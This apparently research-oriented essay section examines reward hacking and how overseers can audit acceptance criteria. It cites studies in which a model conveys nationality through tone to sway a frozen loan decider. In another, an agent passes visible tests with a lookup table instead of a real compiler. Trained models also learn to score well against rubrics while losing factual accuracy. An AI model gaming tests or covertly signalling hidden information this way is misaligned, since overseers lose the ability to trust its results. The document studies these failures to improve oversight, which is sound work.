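An overseer might hope to make up for a weak list with a more careful judge instead of repairing the list. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how far this helps in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A weak model scored the answers against the rubrics in some runs, and a strong model did so in others. Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel.

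The strong scorer made far fewer mistakes. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected between 15% and 21% of the criteria that the strong scorer newly credited during training. For the weak scorer, the share rose from 39% to 65%.

The researchers then had the panel compare medical answers from the original model and the model trained with the strong scorer. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

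This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to criteria that penalised falsehoods or other unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it might mislead. Refund criteria A and B have the same bias, because they require a success code, an id and a status but don't rule out a false report of success.

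Better scoring reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak scorer and 0.95 with the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the missing penalties caused the remaining loss, which would take an experiment that changed the rubrics. The judges were models, not doctors or scientists.

The panel's reversal suggests that an inspector who first looks at finished work without the approved list has a better chance of noticing what the list omits. The same three models detected the decline when they judged the answers as a whole, but favoured the worse answers when they applied the rubrics. They were presumably following instructions rather than overlooking anything, but an evaluator that scores an endpoint against an approved list does the same.

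In both experiments, someone other than the agent wrote the criteria. The researchers wrote the 222 tests, and the rubrics came from an existing collection. The results therefore show the harm an omission can do once work begins, whoever is responsible for it. They don't show how often agents propose criteria with such omissions, or how often a reviewer would have caught them beforehand.

### Why approval shouldn't simply learn from results

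If finished work exposes weak criteria, trainers might want to base approval of a proposal on how the work turned out. *RLHS* (2025) makes a related argument about chatbots that advise customers. A user who rates advice immediately is rating how they expect it to turn out, so training on those ratings can encourage the chatbot to manipulate the user's expectations. *RLHS* proposes showing a simulated outcome to the person or model before they rate the advice.

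Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar with MONA in their loan experiment, where a model rewrites applications to leave out the applicant's nationality. They had a frozen model, one that training no longer changes, make the loan decision from each rewrite, and they used the score of that decision as the approval reward for the rewrite. The reward hacking came back when they used this reward.

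The model in training got no credit for its own later decisions, so training didn't reward it for cooperating with its future self. But training did reward it for influencing the frozen model. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so judging by cash flow earned 0.4 on average and judging by nationality earned 1. As before, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model decided accordingly. Because approval was based on the final score, the flaw in that score also affected the earlier step.

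The same would happen with acceptance criteria. Suppose trainers approve a refund list by having a frozen agent build to it and checking whether the work passes. Using the earlier probabilities, the easy list scores 0.95 and the full list 0.50. A reviewer model trained on old records to predict whether work will pass would also rate the easy list higher, even if nobody builds anything.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of arriving at an approval reward, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column applies each one to the refund criteria.

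| How the overseer decides | Question about the refund list |
|---|---|
| Predict how they would finish the task themselves | Would this list help me build a good endpoint? |
| Predict how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Will this list lead the agent to a good endpoint? |
| Ask a better predictor | What do payments specialists, or a prediction market, expect? |
| Finish the task themselves and use the score | How does the endpoint score when I build it to this list? |
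| Let the agent finish in a simulator | How does the agent's endpoint score with a simulated card processor? |
| Use the real outcome | How does the agent's endpoint score in the real world? |

The last method is ordinary reinforcement learning. The fifth has nearly the same incentives, except that the agent can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. The fourth has the weakness seen in the loan experiment, because an agent can nudge the overseer into unknowingly completing a trick. Farquhar and colleagues used the second in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases, since judging a plan is easier than carrying it out.

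Asking a better predictor can still leave weak criteria unnoticed. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high score and bet on it without telling anyone why. Payments specialists paid to predict whether the work will pass would also favour the easy list. The overseer should instead ask the specialists what is missing from the list.

Nobody has yet compared all six methods in a realistic setting. Heath's short trials in the box-pushing game covered only part of the range.

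The two proposals address different failures. An agent might win approval with a reassuring summary of its list, and seeing the outcome would help an overseer correct this single-step hack. But rewarding the agent for the outcome worsens multi-step hacking, in which it proposes a list because the list will be easy to pass. Farquhar and colleagues would keep outcomes out of the approval reward and address single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving the overseer more help in evaluating each step. If trainers had a measure of results that no agent could fool, they could safely reward proposals by their results, but they would have little need for acceptance criteria.

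### Held-back checks

Overseers can learn from results without rewarding the agent for them. They can run a *held-back check*, a test of the finished work that the agent neither wrote nor saw. They would use its result only for audit and leave it out of the reward for both the proposal and the work.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used such checks on 30 programming tasks, from reading a simple data format to building an operating system's core. The agents could run visible tests, each of which covered one feature of the specification. The held-back tests combined those features but added no new requirements. If $s_{\text{visible}}$ and $s_{\text{held}}$ are the shares of each kind that a program passes, the gap is

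$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held}} .$$

Every model came close to a full score on the visible tests, but the held-back scores varied widely. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-back ones. In another task, the agent had to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. It instead wrote a program that looked up the expected results of the visible tests in a stored table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-back ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-back ones, but the search procedure kept the lookup program because it scored higher on the visible tests.

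The largest gaps also grew with the size of the task, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, even though most of the failures they examined weren't deliberate. *Countdown-Code* (2026) holds that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to show reward hacking. An overseer auditing criteria doesn't need to settle this. A solution that meets every criterion but fails a valid held-back check is a bad solution inside $C$, so the criteria are weak by definition, whatever the agent intended. Passing the check proves much less, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a small gap doesn't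 establish that a program is correct.

An overseer who knows enough to write a held-back check for double payments should also add a rule against them to the criteria. The approved list can say that repeated requests must produce one refund, while the exact test, including its amounts and timing, stays hidden. Held-back checks are therefore best at exposing narrow solutions and easy tests. They expose an omission only if their author thought of the missing requirement or discovered it by using the finished work.

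Holding tests back can also make the work worse, because agents use tests to avoid breaking things. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had agents handle a series of requests in the same codebase. Letting them see the tests for earlier requests raised results by 4 to 5 percentage points for the two models with clean comparisons. In *The Check Becomes the Spec*, Crosley says he compromises by showing agents most of the checks and running a hidden portion only at the end. He gives no measurements of how well this works.

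A hidden check loses its value once the overseer sends the agent its result and asks for another attempt, because the agent can then work towards passing it. When an audit fails, the overseer can instead repair the endpoint without changing the agent's reward, and add the fault to the company's review form or collection of mutants so the next reviewer knows to ask about it. If a company keeps whichever agent does best in its audits, there is still some pressure towards passing them, but much less than if it adjusted a model after every attempt.

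An audit can reveal a habit in an agent's proposals without covering every job. If an agent leaves the transfer out of 5% of its criteria lists for refund endpoints, and the matching endpoints send no money, a check of 60 randomly chosen endpoints has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them ($1 - 0.95^{60}$). But sampling doesn't protect customers who use the unchecked endpoints, so a company should test every endpoint that can move money.

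### Planting the same omission at both stages

None of these experiments compares the two stages directly. To do that, researchers could extend the deletion test from the previous section, in which they remove one criterion from a list that experienced engineers consider complete, by having an agent build to the shortened list. The agent would sometimes meet the missing requirement anyway, and the researchers would have to count those cases separately because the omission did no harm. In the other cases, the same omission would be both a gap in the criteria and a fault in the work.

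They would then assign reviewers at random to see one of these:

- the request and the proposed criteria
- the request and the finished work, which they could run
- the request, the finished work, the criteria and a report that every criterion had passed

All the reviewers would have the same amount of time. As in the deletion test, some would get complete lists and sound work. The omissions should include an obvious one, such as sending no money; a rare technical one, such as simultaneous requests; and one specific to the business, such as a manager's approval. Reviewers may well catch different kinds of omission before the work than after it, and an average over all three kinds would hide that.

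If reviewers of the criteria caught about as many omissions as reviewers of the work, the proposal would clearly be the better place to look, because mistakes take much less effort to fix there. If they caught far fewer, the answer would depend on how much effort the late repairs took. Comparing the last two groups would measure how much an approved list sways reviewers. If a reviewer finds the fault in an endpoint but misses it when the same endpoint comes with a list and a perfect score, the approval has misled them.
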